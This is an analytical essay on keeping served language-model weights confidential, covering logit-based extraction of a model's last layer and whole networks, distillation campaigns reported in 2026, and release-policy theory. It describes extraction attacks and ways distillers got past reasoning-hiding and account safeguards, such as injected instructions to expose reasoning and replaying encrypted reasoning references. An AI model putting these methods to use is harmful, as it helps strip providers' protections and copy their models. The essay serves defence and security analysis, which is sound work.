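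More of *G* can be resolved in principle. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, rely on the fact that normalization puts hidden vectors on a sphere. The last layer stretches and rotates this sphere, so the logits lie on a high-dimensional ellipse whose shape depends on *W*. For a model of width d, fitting the ellipse takes on the order of d³ log d queries and d⁶ computing steps. They fitted it for a model with a million parameters and a width of 64. At a width of 4,096, the d⁶ term is about 70 billion times larger. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026) cites a somewhat faster algorithm but describes the fitting as still demanding in practice.

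### After the providers tightened their interfaces

OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces in response to the 2024 attacks, but the changes were partial at first. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes an OpenAI interface that still accepted logit bias and returned the top token's logprob, which is enough for a slower version of the attack. Without the logprob, an attacker can still raise a token's bias until the server outputs it instead of R. The bias at the switch equals the gap between the two logits. Carlini and colleagues' best method without logprobs needed 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 when they had five logprobs.

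By July 2026, according to Ellis and colleagues, most commercial providers had removed logit bias and returned at most the logprob of the chosen token. Their attack, NightVision, works despite these restrictions. It sends unusual prompts, such as mixtures of scripts and symbols, that almost any token may follow. It samples each prompt up to a million times, until the same thousands of tokens have appeared under many different prompts, and then estimates the model's width by counting the independent directions in the resulting table. On 32 open models, the estimated width was off by 23% on average and exactly right for four. Most runs needed between 10¹¹ and 10¹² tokens. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, the median run would cost about $400,000 and give only an approximate width. NightVision also estimates depth and total size, but this requires response times, which are a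 side channel.

If the interface returns only text, an attacker can approximate a token's probability by sampling the same prompt repeatedly and counting how often the token appears, as *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) does to test where a model came from. But measuring a rare token's probability, say one in a million, to within about 10% takes around 100 million samples, and the rank calculation needs thousands of such measurements for each of thousands of prompts. Recovering the last layer this way therefore looks impractical.

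Total size is easier to estimate from text. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asks models obscure factual questions, on the theory that storing more facts takes more parameters. Li calibrated the test on 93 open models. For models held out of the calibration, the estimates were typically off by a factor of about 1.5, and 86% were within a factor of three. The test underestimates the size of models that refuse to answer. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, gets a lower bound on a model's size from how well it continues famous texts. A company that regards its parameter count as secret should probably assume that competitors roughly know it.

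### A leak through rounding

An interface that keeps logit bias may leak more than its designers intended. In exact arithmetic, adding the same amount to every logit does not change the probabilities or the winning token under any bias, so the common level of the logits should stay hidden. Chen and Gong (2026) showed in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* that floating-point arithmetic exposes it. Floating-point numbers are spaced more widely as they get larger, with the spacing doubling at each power of two.

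Logits of 30 and 28 for two tokens give the same probabilities as logits of 29.875 and 27.875. In both cases, a bias of 2 is then added to the first token and a bias of 4 + 3 × 2⁻²¹ to the second. In the first case, rounding removes the extra 3 × 2⁻²¹ and both sums are 32, so the tokens tie. In the second case, the sums are just below 32, where floating-point numbers are closer together, so the second sum stays larger after rounding and the second token wins. If the server resolves ties in favour of the first token, one reply distinguishes the two cases.

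Under stated assumptions about the arithmetic, a search built from such comparisons finds the true logits of a pair of tokens in at most 52 queries, using only the server's choice of token. The search succeeded on all 128 test prompts for a small Qwen model in each of three widely used serving programs. Chen and Gong also extracted the whole last layer of a small model, with 512 tokens and a width of 64, up to an invertible *G* and without the usual unknown shift.

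Suppose one server holds *W* and another holds the same matrix with one fixed vector added to every row. If the specification defines the permitted answer in exact arithmetic, the two servers have the same permitted answers to every query, yet a customer can tell them apart. That violates conditional noninterference, and the violation would not show up in a proof that treated floating-point numbers as real numbers. A simple fix is for the server to subtract the largest logit from all of them before adding any bias, which removes the amount that the fixed vector adds to every logit. In Chen and Gong's controlled tests, this removed every difference of this kind without changing which tokens ranked first.

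### Whole networks, and what "the same weights" means

Researchers have extracted complete networks of a simpler kind, built from ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron computes a weighted sum and outputs it if it is positive, and outputs zero otherwise. Take a network with one input and one neuron:

f(x) = 3 · max(0, 2x − 4)

The output is zero up to x = 2 and then rises with a slope of 6. An attacker who moves x in small steps can find the kink and measure the slope. With many inputs, the kink becomes a flat surface whose direction gives the neuron's weights up to a scale factor. The attacker maps these surfaces for the first layer, removes that layer's effect by calculation, and moves on to the next. Finding each neuron's sign, meaning the side of the surface on which it is active, is difficult because many other neurons in a deep network contribute to the slope at the same time.

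In the example, the attacker cannot tell 3 · max(0, 2x − 4) from 6 · max(0, x − 2). Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weight by the same number leaves the function unchanged. So does reordering the neurons in a layer. A layer of 1,000 neurons has 1,000 free scale factors and 1,000! equivalent orderings. Different weights can also give the same function in a transformer, since the matrices inside an attention head (the component that combines information from different positions) can change in ways that cancel out.

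Since customers could not recover the exact weights, a specification should forbid them from recovering a functionally equal model, which gives the same output as the original on every input.

In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) explain why matching a network's predictions on a set of test inputs does not pin down its parameters. Their experiments also show how hard it is to recover deep layers. Even with privileged access to gradients and hidden values, their method recovered none of the neurons in the deepest hidden layer of their largest ReLU network. It recovered 51 to 57 when they used Leaky ReLU, a variant that never goes completely flat.

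Attacks on ReLU networks have nonetheless improved quickly. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) traces this work to a 2020 attack by Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov that used numerical outputs. A 2024 attack needed only the final label, such as "dog" or "cat", but took exponential time. An attacker who sees only labels follows the boundary between two answers and looks for bends, which occur where the boundary crosses a neuron's surface. *Normal Alignment* (2026) reports a way to find all the signs in polynomial time, and *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) describes a complete attack from labels alone, so hiding the numerical outputs does not protect a small network of this type.

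### Why large transformers have held out

In 2024, Carlini and colleagues listed five reasons why these attacks failed on production language models. The models take tokens as input, so an attacker cannot change the input in tiny steps. They use activation functions other than ReLU. They contain attention, normalization and skip connections. They are far larger than any network extracted so far, and their outputs have limited precision.

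Some of that list is now out of date. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) proved that chosen queries suffice to recover a single attention head efficiently, although learning from random examples is hard. In December 2026, Zheng, Chen and Dong extracted a complete transformer layer with attention, normalization, skip connections and a modern activation function in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*. The largest version had 1,049,088 parameters. The attack used fewer than half as many queries as parameters and worked at the low precisions that real servers use. At 16-bit precision, the copy's outputs differed from the original's by less than 1%. The paper is labeled as having substantial AI contributions, so human effort may not limit the pace of this research for long.

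Large obstacles remain. Zheng and colleagues' attacker feeds arbitrary numerical vectors directly into one synthetic layer and reads a full vector out. A customer of a weight server can only choose tokens, whose vectors come from a fixed table, and sees the result after dozens of layers and a sampling step. Another group extracted several layers at once in November 2026, but from small synthetic models, with every final hidden vector visible and using very high-precision arithmetic. No published attack recovers a complete production-scale language model through its ordinary interface, but no theorem rules one out.

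### Defences against exact extraction

The most effective known defence is to remove logit bias, or to replace it with a list of tokens that the model must not produce. This changes the permitted answer, so a specification can state it and a proof can check it. Restricting logprobs as well makes the remaining attacks much more expensive, but it disadvantages honest customers. Restricting logprobs while keeping logit bias is weaker. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that an attacker would then need about 800,000 calls for one full output, but far fewer once somebody has found the disguised matrix, which they could publish for others to use.

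Adding noise to the logits also hinders the attack, but somewhat reduces output quality. The noise must depend on a secret seed, or the attacker can subtract it. If the server adds fresh noise to every query, the attacker can also reduce it to a tenth by averaging 100 repeats of the same query. Carlini and colleagues suggest a more targeted defense: the server appends random numbers to the hidden vector and small extra columns to *W*, so that the model appears wider than it is. They made GPT-2 Small look like a model of width 1,024. This misleads someone measuring the width but conceals little else.

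A limit on logit-bias queries per prompt has to be below d, because the attacker needs about d logits from each prompt. But a limit calculated from d would reveal d, and an attacker with many accounts can divide the queries among them unless the server pools its records across customers. Software that looks for suspicious query patterns has a poor record against attackers who know about it.

A cap on total output guarantees a limit on how much information about the weights can leak through replies, whatever the attack. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂(100,000), or about 16.6 bits. An exact copy of a trillion-parameter model with 8 × 10¹² bits of weights therefore requires at least 480 billion tokens of replies if the weights can't be compressed. Compression lowers this figure in proportion, and returning a 32-bit logprob with every token cuts it to about a third.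 Ten billion tokens of plain text carry at most 21 gigabytes, or 2% of such a model. This limit does not prevent an attacker from training an imitation, for which ten billion tokens would be a very large training set.

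## Copying a model's abilities by distillation

A rival that has gathered a large set of replies can train on them just as it would on any other text. The model that wrote the replies is the teacher, and the model that learns from them is the student. The student goes through each reply one token at a time, giving a probability to every token that might come next. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

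L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where x is the prompt, yₜ is the teacher's t-th token and p is the student's probability. Suppose the teacher answered "Paris" and the student gave that token a probability of 0.2. This position adds 1.61 to the loss. Once the student gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9, the position adds only 0.11.

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), who popularised the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained students on the teacher's whole list of probabilities. Withholding logprobs only slows distillation, because a customer who receives only text can still estimate those probabilities from many replies. If the teacher's probabilities for three tokens are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, a thousand replies to the same prompt will contain them about 670, 240 and 90 times, and a student trained on those replies will end up with nearly the same probabilities.

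The most valuable replies for distillation include the teacher's reasoning. Current models write out pages of working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer a hard question. The working shows what the teacher tried, where that failed and what it did next. A student trained only on the final answer to a competition problem, such as "204", learns little about how to solve the next one.

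The distiller can also use the teacher to write practice tasks or grade the student's own attempts, and then train the student by reinforcement learning, which rewards the attempts that score well.

### Why no confidentiality property forbids it

A student depends on the teacher's weights w only through the answers that the customer received:

student = Train(q, ans(w, q), s)

Here s stands for everything the customer supplies, including the starting model, other data and random choices. If two teachers give the same answers to the queries q, they produce the same student. Conditional noninterference therefore still holds for an observer who sees both the replies and the student. Information-preserving refinement doesn't prevent distillation either, because an emulator that can query the specification can also train a student.

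The student's weights also differ from the teacher's, so they contain no copied secret that the owner could look for afterwards. A security game that compares outputs would need a similarity threshold, but a student can fix the same software bugs as its teacher while wording nearly every reply differently.

The release was authorised only in the formal sense that the server was allowed to send that reply to that account. The account holder may have lied about who they were and broken the terms of service, but the definition of what the observer sees includes none of this. A specification can make distillation harder only by changing the replies, how many are sent or who receives them.

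### The campaigns reported in 2026

Three American developers made accusations of distillation in February 2026. Anthropic made the most detailed ones in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), alleging that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic does not sell access in China, so the companies allegedly went through proxy services that resell it. DeepSeek's prompts included requests to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer step by step and to grade replies against a rubric. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

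Google described an attack of 100,000 queries on its Gemini models, according to the policy site Lawfare. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically harvesting outputs.

Anthropic published larger numbers in September, in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count |
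|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | – | – |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |

These traffic counts are minimums, and not all of the traffic was new training data. Zhipu, for example, used most of one large batch of requests to clean up reasoning traces it had already collected. Moonshot and DeepSeek reportedly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, showed those customers Claude's replies and kept copies for training.

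In a joint advisory the same month, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six companies of taking billions of tokens since at least late 2024: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies wrote that the Chinese government was probably aware of it, and called distillation the core of these companies' strategy.

The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but neither teacher model was on sale until after that period. The mistake may be only in the dates, but it makes the list weak evidence of which teacher trained which student.

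The accused companies have mostly kept quiet. None of the three named in February had responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. In September, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, whose story ABC News ran as *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). China's commerce ministry did respond, calling the accusations groundless and describing distillation as a common practice that American companies also use, including on Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

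In July a White House official said that Moonshot had drawn on Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, disputed this. He said that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days would be a world record, according to the Chinese business site 华尔街见闻 (*白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). This defence is weak because Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* dates Fable's system card to 9 June, 36 days before K3, and a developer can in any case distil into a model that it has almost finished training.

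The accusation isn't well supported in public either. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that researchers saw a lack of evidence for it. The agencies repeated the accusation in September, but Anthropic wrote that only one of its distillation cases involved a model of Fable's class. The attempt on Fable that Anthropic describes was by Zhipu.

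None of these campaigns needed nearly as much data as the weights contain. Anthropic reports exchanges, not tokens, so comparing the two requires a guess about reply length. At 2,000 tokens per reply, the 16 million exchanges reported in February come to 32 billion tokens. These could carry at most about 66 gigabytes of information, or 7% of the size of a trillion-parameter model stored at 8 bits per weight. On the same assumption, the maximum for Alibaba's 151 million exchanges is 63%. The true figures are probably far lower, because ordinary text is highly predictable and much of the remaining information comes from the prompt and the sampling seed.

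### How much ability transfers

Early results were discouraging for distillers. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained open models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data from ChatGPT. Human raters judged the resulting models' replies competitive with ChatGPT's, but the models had mostly learned its style and had closed little or none of the performance gap on tasks that the training data did not cover heavily.

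Reasoning traces gave much better results. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) provides one of the clearest measurements. DeepSeek trained R1 with reinforcement learning, then used it as the teacher for smaller open models, which were fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning traces. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, R1 scored 79.8% and a student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%. The same 32-billion-parameter starting model scored only 47% when trained directly with large-scale reinforcement learning instead.

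Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) needed far less data in *s1*. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 problems with traces from one of Google's Gemini models. The fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 accelerators, and the student's score on the same contest rose from 27% to 50%. Even if every trace had run to 10,000 tokens, the training set could have carried at most 21 megabytes of information, about 1/48,000 of the size of a trillion-parameter model's weights. The student had probably learned most of the mathematics in its earlier training and needed to learn how to use it over many steps. If so, a rival with a strong model of its own has more to gain from distillation than a rival with no model.

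Sceptics argue that this doesn't extend to abilities that come from reinforcement learning, especially long tasks with tools. A model trained that way learns from its own attempts, including its mistakes. A student copying transcripts sees only the situations its teacher got into, and after one slip it may be in a situation they don't cover. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that if an imitator errs with probability ε at each step of a task with T steps, the expected number of extra bad steps can grow as T²ε instead of Tε. With an error rate of 0.1% and 100 steps, that means up to 10 extra bad steps instead of 0.1.

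This is a worst case, and the R1 experiment counts against the argument, because the teacher got its reasoning ability from reinforcement learning and the student acquired much of it from transcripts alone. Reasoning traces also contain mistakes and recoveries, so the student gets some practice in both. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that distillation could add reasoning patterns that the student lacked, while the reinforcement learning they tested mostly made models more reliable at producing solutions they could already reach (*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*). A distiller can also do reinforcement learning afterwards with the teacher as grader, and Anthropic described DeepSeek using Claude this way.

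Contest mathematics has short answers that are easy to check, so results on it don't show how well distillation works for a day-long programming task. Anthropic reports that distillation gave significant gains in agentic work, coding and reasoning in its own research, using fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but it gives no figures. There is good reason for caution about both sides, as Raffel (2026) argues in *Updates, August 2026*, because the people who carry out such attacks won't describe their methods and their accusers are likely to exaggerate the danger.

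Distillation alone may not let a developer overtake the model it copies. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that Chinese developers "can never get ahead of us" by distilling, and DeepSeek's researchers wrote in 2025 that advancing the frontier might still take stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. But a student model can go on to other training once it has caught up. Even a rival that reaches only 90% of a model's ability, at a fraction of the cost, may harm the model's owner.

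### Checking accounts and watching traffic

The simplest defence is to refuse service to distillers. Anthropic has tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes distillers had used most often to gain access. It can also require proof of identity when an account looks suspicious. The results so far aren't encouraging. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. After Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic moved to a second pool. The totals rose steeply between February and September, though better detection may explain some of the increase.

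Caps on each account don't help much either. The 16 million exchanges in the February report average about 670 per account, which a busy developer might send in a week. Even at Alibaba's peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, the average was under 860 per account. Lower caps would affect honest customers first. Identity checks take up those customers' time and reduce their privacy, and they don't stop a distiller from buying transcripts from a reseller, as SenseTime allegedly did.

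Companies therefore also look for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, synchronised timing and thousands of variations on one prompt. The agencies suggest watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance. Looking for such patterns has caught some campaigns in progress, including MiniMax's, but nobody can say what fraction, because a company can count only the campaigns it finds. Proxy services make distillers' requests harder to detect by mixing them with those of unrelated customers. Requests that Moonshot or DeepSeek forwarded from real users would be harder still to identify by content, because they were ordinary work.

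An honest researcher who runs 10,000 similar benchmark questions may look like a distiller, so false alarms are likely. Analysis across many requests also requires the company to keep records of them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an independent blogger's commentary on the company's report of that name, notes that Anthropic is moving towards 30-day retention for its most capable models. The main purpose is to catch cyber and biological misuse, but customers who had chosen zero retention would lose that option.

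### Withholding the reasoning

Because traces are so useful to a student model, a server can return a summary instead. Anthropic's servers summarise the model's main reasoning and, for its Fable 5 model, the commentary between tool calls. A smaller model rewrites any such passage of 50 to 500 tokens as a shorter paraphrase. Anthropic tested this by training base models on real transcripts. According to the blogger's account, summarising clearly reduced the students' gains in agentic coding and cyber tasks, but results in biology were mixed, and Anthropic described the defences as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate bypass.

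Distillers have found several ways to extract hidden reasoning. Anthropic reports that Alibaba added a fixed instruction to every request, telling Claude to write its reasoning between text tags before the answer. Claude's interface returns a coded reference to the hidden reasoning so that a later request in the same conversation can reuse it. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into full reasoning traces. Another lab tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, and built a larger campaign on the few that worked.

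Closing those holes may not be enough. Raffel points to research in which training a separate model to fill in the missing traces seemed to work fine. A distiller could then build a usable training set from questions and answers alone, although nobody outside these companies knows whether any of them does this.

Replacing the full reasoning trace with a paraphrase can also make debugging harder for honest developers, because the paraphrase may omit the step that explains why an agent did something strange. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic also stopped new accounts from editing the instructions, tools or messages that come before the model's reasoning in a conversation. This blocks a common extraction trick, but some legitimate software also trims or rewrites old messages to save space.

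### Altering the replies

A server can also keep the reasoning visible but make it harder to learn from. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to do this in *Antidistillation Sampling*. They use a small proxy model with weights θ as a stand-in for the unknown student, and a loss ℓ(θ) that is high when the proxy does badly at some task, such as mathematics. One training step of size η on a token x changes this loss by about

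η ∇ℓ(θ) · ∇log p(x; θ)

Calculating this separately for every token in the vocabulary would be far too slow. But the same product also measures how fast log p(x) rises as the proxy's weights move in the direction that makes it worse. The server can therefore compare the proxy with a slightly damaged copy:

Δ(x) = [log p(x; θ + ε∇ℓ(θ)) − log p(x; θ)] / ε

The server adds λΔ(x) to each token's score before sampling. If the original proxy gives a token a probability of 0.50 and the damaged copy gives it 0.51, learning that token probably makes a student worse, so the server chooses it more often. λ sets how strongly the server favors such tokens.

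In tests on mathematics problems, students trained on these traces did considerably worse than students trained on ordinary samples from an equally accurate teacher. But the teacher's accuracy fell as λ rose, and every token required two extra passes through the proxy. Honest customers would get somewhat worse answers and pay for the extra computing. A distiller can also discard traces that end in a wrong answer, or mix in data from other teachers.

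A proof requires the adjusted scores to be part of the permitted answer, because a general freedom to alter replies would allow a refinement attack.

The American agencies recommend a more targeted version, in which companies subtly alter their replies to suspected distillers. Customers whom the company has wrongly suspected then get altered replies too, and may never find out. Anthropic faced this problem in June 2026 with a related safeguard. Fable 5's system card announced hidden measures to make the model less effective at frontier AI development. Willison (2026), who objected to the measures, noted that the company expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic's interventions against distillation, by contrast, were visible to users. According to the commentator thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic withdrew the hidden measures within 48 hours and began openly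 moving affected users to a weaker model. Forethought argues that such silent changes undermine the public's reasonable confidence in how models behave. Professional distillers may soon detect the changes anyway, since the agencies report that distillers check the quality of replies for signs of countermeasures.

Open refusals avoid that problem and can hinder copying somewhat. Anthropic says Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's cyber abilities after the model's safeguards made its attempt less effective. Zhipu's staff then switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model, because they judged those safeguards to be weaker.

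### Fingerprints that survive into the student

A company that cannot prevent distillation may still be able to prove that it happened by watermarking its model's outputs. In one common method, the server uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" halves at each step, then slightly raises the scores of the green tokens. Ordinary text is about 50% green. A student model trained on watermarked text learns a slight preference for green tokens, which the owner can measure by querying the student. If 53% of 10,000 tokens from the student are green, that is 300 more than expected, or six standard deviations, which would almost never happen by chance.

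In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) detected training on watermarked text with high confidence, even when it made up only 5% of the student's training data. For honest users, the main effect of such a watermark is a small shift in word choice, which matters most when only a few words would fit.

However, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* that a distiller can remove an inherited watermark by paraphrasing the training data, or can cancel it in the finished student with little loss of what the student has learned. A watermark that survives doesn't prove a covert campaign, because customers post a popular model's replies all over the web, and a developer who collects web pages in good faith will train on some of them.

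## Writing the release policy for a model-serving interface

Removing logit bias, rounding logprobs and summarising reasoning all change what a weight server may send. A proof can cover these decisions only if they are written into a release policy, which lists what the server may declassify, to whom, where and when. A rule such as "the model may answer" is too vague because it doesn't specify whether an answer includes a count of hidden reasoning tokens, or even whether it must come from the model the customer requested.

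### Four questions and some sanity checks

In *Declassification*, Sabelfeld and Sands classify the published definitions of permitted release by what information a system releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens, and when. In one of their examples, a policy lets a shop log up to four digits of a credit card number for each purchase. The policy limits what is released but not who controls the release, so an attacker who can choose the digits can collect the whole number over several purchases. OpenAI's interface had much the same flaw in early 2024, because logit bias let customers choose which tokens' logprobs they received.

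Sabelfeld and Sands also propose principles for checking whether a definition makes sense, including conservativity, which requires that a policy with no permitted releases amount to noninterference. A policy writer can test this by crossing out every release and checking whether the server could still send anything that depends on the weights. This would reveal, for example, an error message the writer forgot to list.

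Semantic consistency requires that replacing ordinary code with equivalent code not change the verdict. An engineer should therefore be able to swap in a faster matrix routine without invalidating the proof. But two routines that round differently are not equivalent, so the policy has to define the permitted reply exactly, including how it is rounded.

Monotonicity of release is the principle that permitting an extra release can never make a secure program insecure. Some reasonable policies break this principle, such as one that lets a program release either an encrypted message or its one-time key, but never both. Marking a harmless extra release in the code could then violate the policy by counting as the second release.

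The most important principle for a weight server is non-occlusion, which means that a permitted release must not hide another leak. A rule that two runs must look alike unless one of them has made a permitted release violates this principle. A weight server makes a permitted release with its first reply, and the rule would then allow it to send the weights. Sabelfeld and Sands show that the rule still satisfies the other three principles.

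They treat a failed check as a warning, not proof that the policy is wrong. Mantel and Reinhard (2007) found that the principles aren't always straightforward to formalize, and that some have more than one sensible formal version.

### Delimited release and the laundering error

Sabelfeld and Myers, in *A Model for Delimited Information Release*, answer the question of what a program may release with a list of expressions, E. For any two starting states s and s′ with the same public data, they require that

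e(s) = e(s′) for every e in E implies view(s) = view(s′)

This is conditional noninterference where the permitted answer is a list of expressions. Each expression takes its value from the state before the program runs.

Suppose the threshold server also holds u, the secret threshold of an unreleased product. The policy permits only the answer to "is x at least w?", and a programmer writes

w := u

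answer := declassify(x ≥ w)

The second line matches the policy word for word, but it now releases information about u. Suppose x = 3 and two runs both start with w = 2, so the permitted answer is yes in both. If u is 1 in the first run and 6 in the second, the program outputs yes in the first and no in the second, which violates delimited release. Sabelfeld and Myers call this laundering. On a weight server, the same two lines would let customers use the current interface to query next year's model.

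A loop makes laundering much worse. In one of their examples, an electronic wallet may reveal only whether its balance covers a purchase. The attacking program starts with a large price, subtracts it from the balance if the balance covers it, then halves the price and repeats the check. This reveals the entire balance, one binary digit at a time.

To prevent laundering, Sabelfeld and Myers forbid a program to change any variable in a released expression before releasing it. This rule suits inference well because the forward pass only reads the weights, and the server can make them read-only after loading. The rule also rejects some harmless programs, such as a server that compresses its weights from 16 bits to 4 in place before using them. In that case, it is probably best to compress the weights first and treat the 4-bit version as the starting state. The policy should name that version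 anyway, since the 16-bit model would sometimes give different replies.

Delimited release does not control where a release happens. The definition builds its list of permitted releases from everything the code marks with "declassify", including code that never runs. A forgotten debugging branch that declassifies the full logits would therefore permit the rest of the server to send them, even if no request could reach that branch. Sabelfeld and Myers mention that the list could be declared in a separate interface, and a weight server should do that.

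### Adding conditions

Some conditions can be written inside an expression, such as "the secret if the customer has paid, and otherwise nothing", but delimited release cannot allow either of two secrets but not both, because it treats everything on the list as released. In *A Logical Account of Secure Declassification*, Banerjee and Naumann (2006) express such policies as conditions on pairs of runs. Their example is a card player who may reveal any one card from a hand. A server could use an either-or rule to allow logprobs or logit bias in a request but not both, though this would not stop the slower attack by Carlini and colleagues, which needs only logit bias.

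In *Declassification predicates for controlled information release*, Smith attaches a condition to each point of release. Under the resulting property, called qualified release, a program may change its variables before releasing a value, but the value must satisfy a predicate that refers to the program's starting state. If the predicate fails, the value stays secret. Smith's example is a company that pays bonuses of up to 10% and then publishes the average salary. The predicate requires the published figure to lie between the old average and 10% above it. Smith implemented the check in Dafny, a program verifier.

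A loose predicate lets a program hide data in the value it releases. If the old average was $50,000, about 5,000 whole-dollar figures satisfy the condition. A malicious program could adjust the bonuses to select one of these figures, leaking about 12 bits of some other secret while still satisfying qualified release. For a weight server, a predicate such as "the token has a reasonable probability" would allow a refinement attack, so the predicate should require the exact token that a reference program computes from the original weights and seed.

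Banerjee, Naumann and Rosenberg, in *Expressive Declassification Policies and Modular Static Enforcement*, offer a convenient format for the whole policy. Each release command has a "flowspec", which states the expression it may release and the conditions that must hold at that moment. In their main example, a clinic may send an insurer a patient's diagnosis but not the doctor's notes. The diagnosis must come from the latest committed version of the record, both members of staff must have valid credentials, and the program must already have written a log entry.

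Banerjee and colleagues also point out that "the starting state" is awkward for a system that runs for years, and they suggest defining sessions. On a weight server, a natural session starts when one model version is loaded and ends when the next one is.

All these definitions set an upper limit on what the program releases, so a server that never replies satisfies them. In *Required Information Release*, Chong (2012) adds a lower limit and calls the combination bounded release. The lower limit has to concern what the recipient can learn. Chong describes a program that should reveal the last four digits of a card number but prints every number from 0 to 9,999 in order, so the output includes the right digits but doesn't tell the reader which ones they are.

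### Going through the fields

Choosing what goes on the list is a commercial and technical judgement, best made one field at a time. The choices below are for a public text service.

| Field | What it depends on | Who needs it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled tokens | Weights, prompt, settings, seed | Everyone | Release |
| Logprobs | Logits | Developers measuring a model's confidence | Withhold, or round and return only the chosen token's |
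| Logit bias | A request setting that changes the logits | Developers controlling word choice | Remove |
| Embeddings | Internal vectors of the model that makes them | Search and clustering software | Use a separate, less valuable model |
| Reasoning | Weights of the model, and of any summariser | Developers debugging agents | Summarise or withhold |
| Encrypted reasoning state | Full reasoning and a key | Agents working over several requests | Tie to one account and conversation |
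| Token counts | Length of reply and hidden reasoning | Customers checking bills | Round |
| Cache indicators | Earlier requests | Customers cutting costs | Release for the customer's own requests |
| Version fingerprint | Server configuration | Customers repeating experiments | Release an assigned label |
| Error messages | Request, sometimes a model's judgement | Developers fixing requests | Use a closed list |
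| Fine-tuned adapters | Customer's data and the base weights | Customers with specialised tasks | Host, but don't hand over |
| Activations and gradients | Weights, very directly | Outside safety evaluators | Keep inside a controlled environment |

**Tokens, logprobs and logit bias.** OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion*, whose examples use GPT-6.2 Astra, still lists logit bias from −100 to 100 and logprobs for up to 20 tokens at each position. It warns that newer reasoning models may not support every setting, so a specification has to follow what the server accepts, not what the page lists. OpenAI recommends its Responses interface for new projects. The reference page for that interface, *Create a model response*, also lists 20 logprobs but has no setting for logit bias. At 32 bits each, 20 logprobs take up 640 bits per token, nearly 40 times the most that the token can carry.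 The main reason to restrict logprobs is that they help an attacker recover the model's last layer.

Customers can still steer the choice of token after logit bias is removed. OpenAI lets them supply a schema that the reply must match. If the server enforces this by blocking all other tokens, a customer can supply a schema with two permitted answers and compare their logits by counting how often each answer appears. At a temperature of 1, a split of 731 to 269 in a thousand replies puts the gap between the two logits at about 1.0, give or take 0.07. This method is slow, and schemas are useful to honest developers, so allowing them seems reasonable as long as the policy lists the schema as an input to the reply.

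Anthropic lets customers choose fewer settings, which leaves an attacker fewer to vary. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, recent Claude models reject any non-default temperature, and the interface version dated 21 October 2026 rejects the temperature setting on every model.

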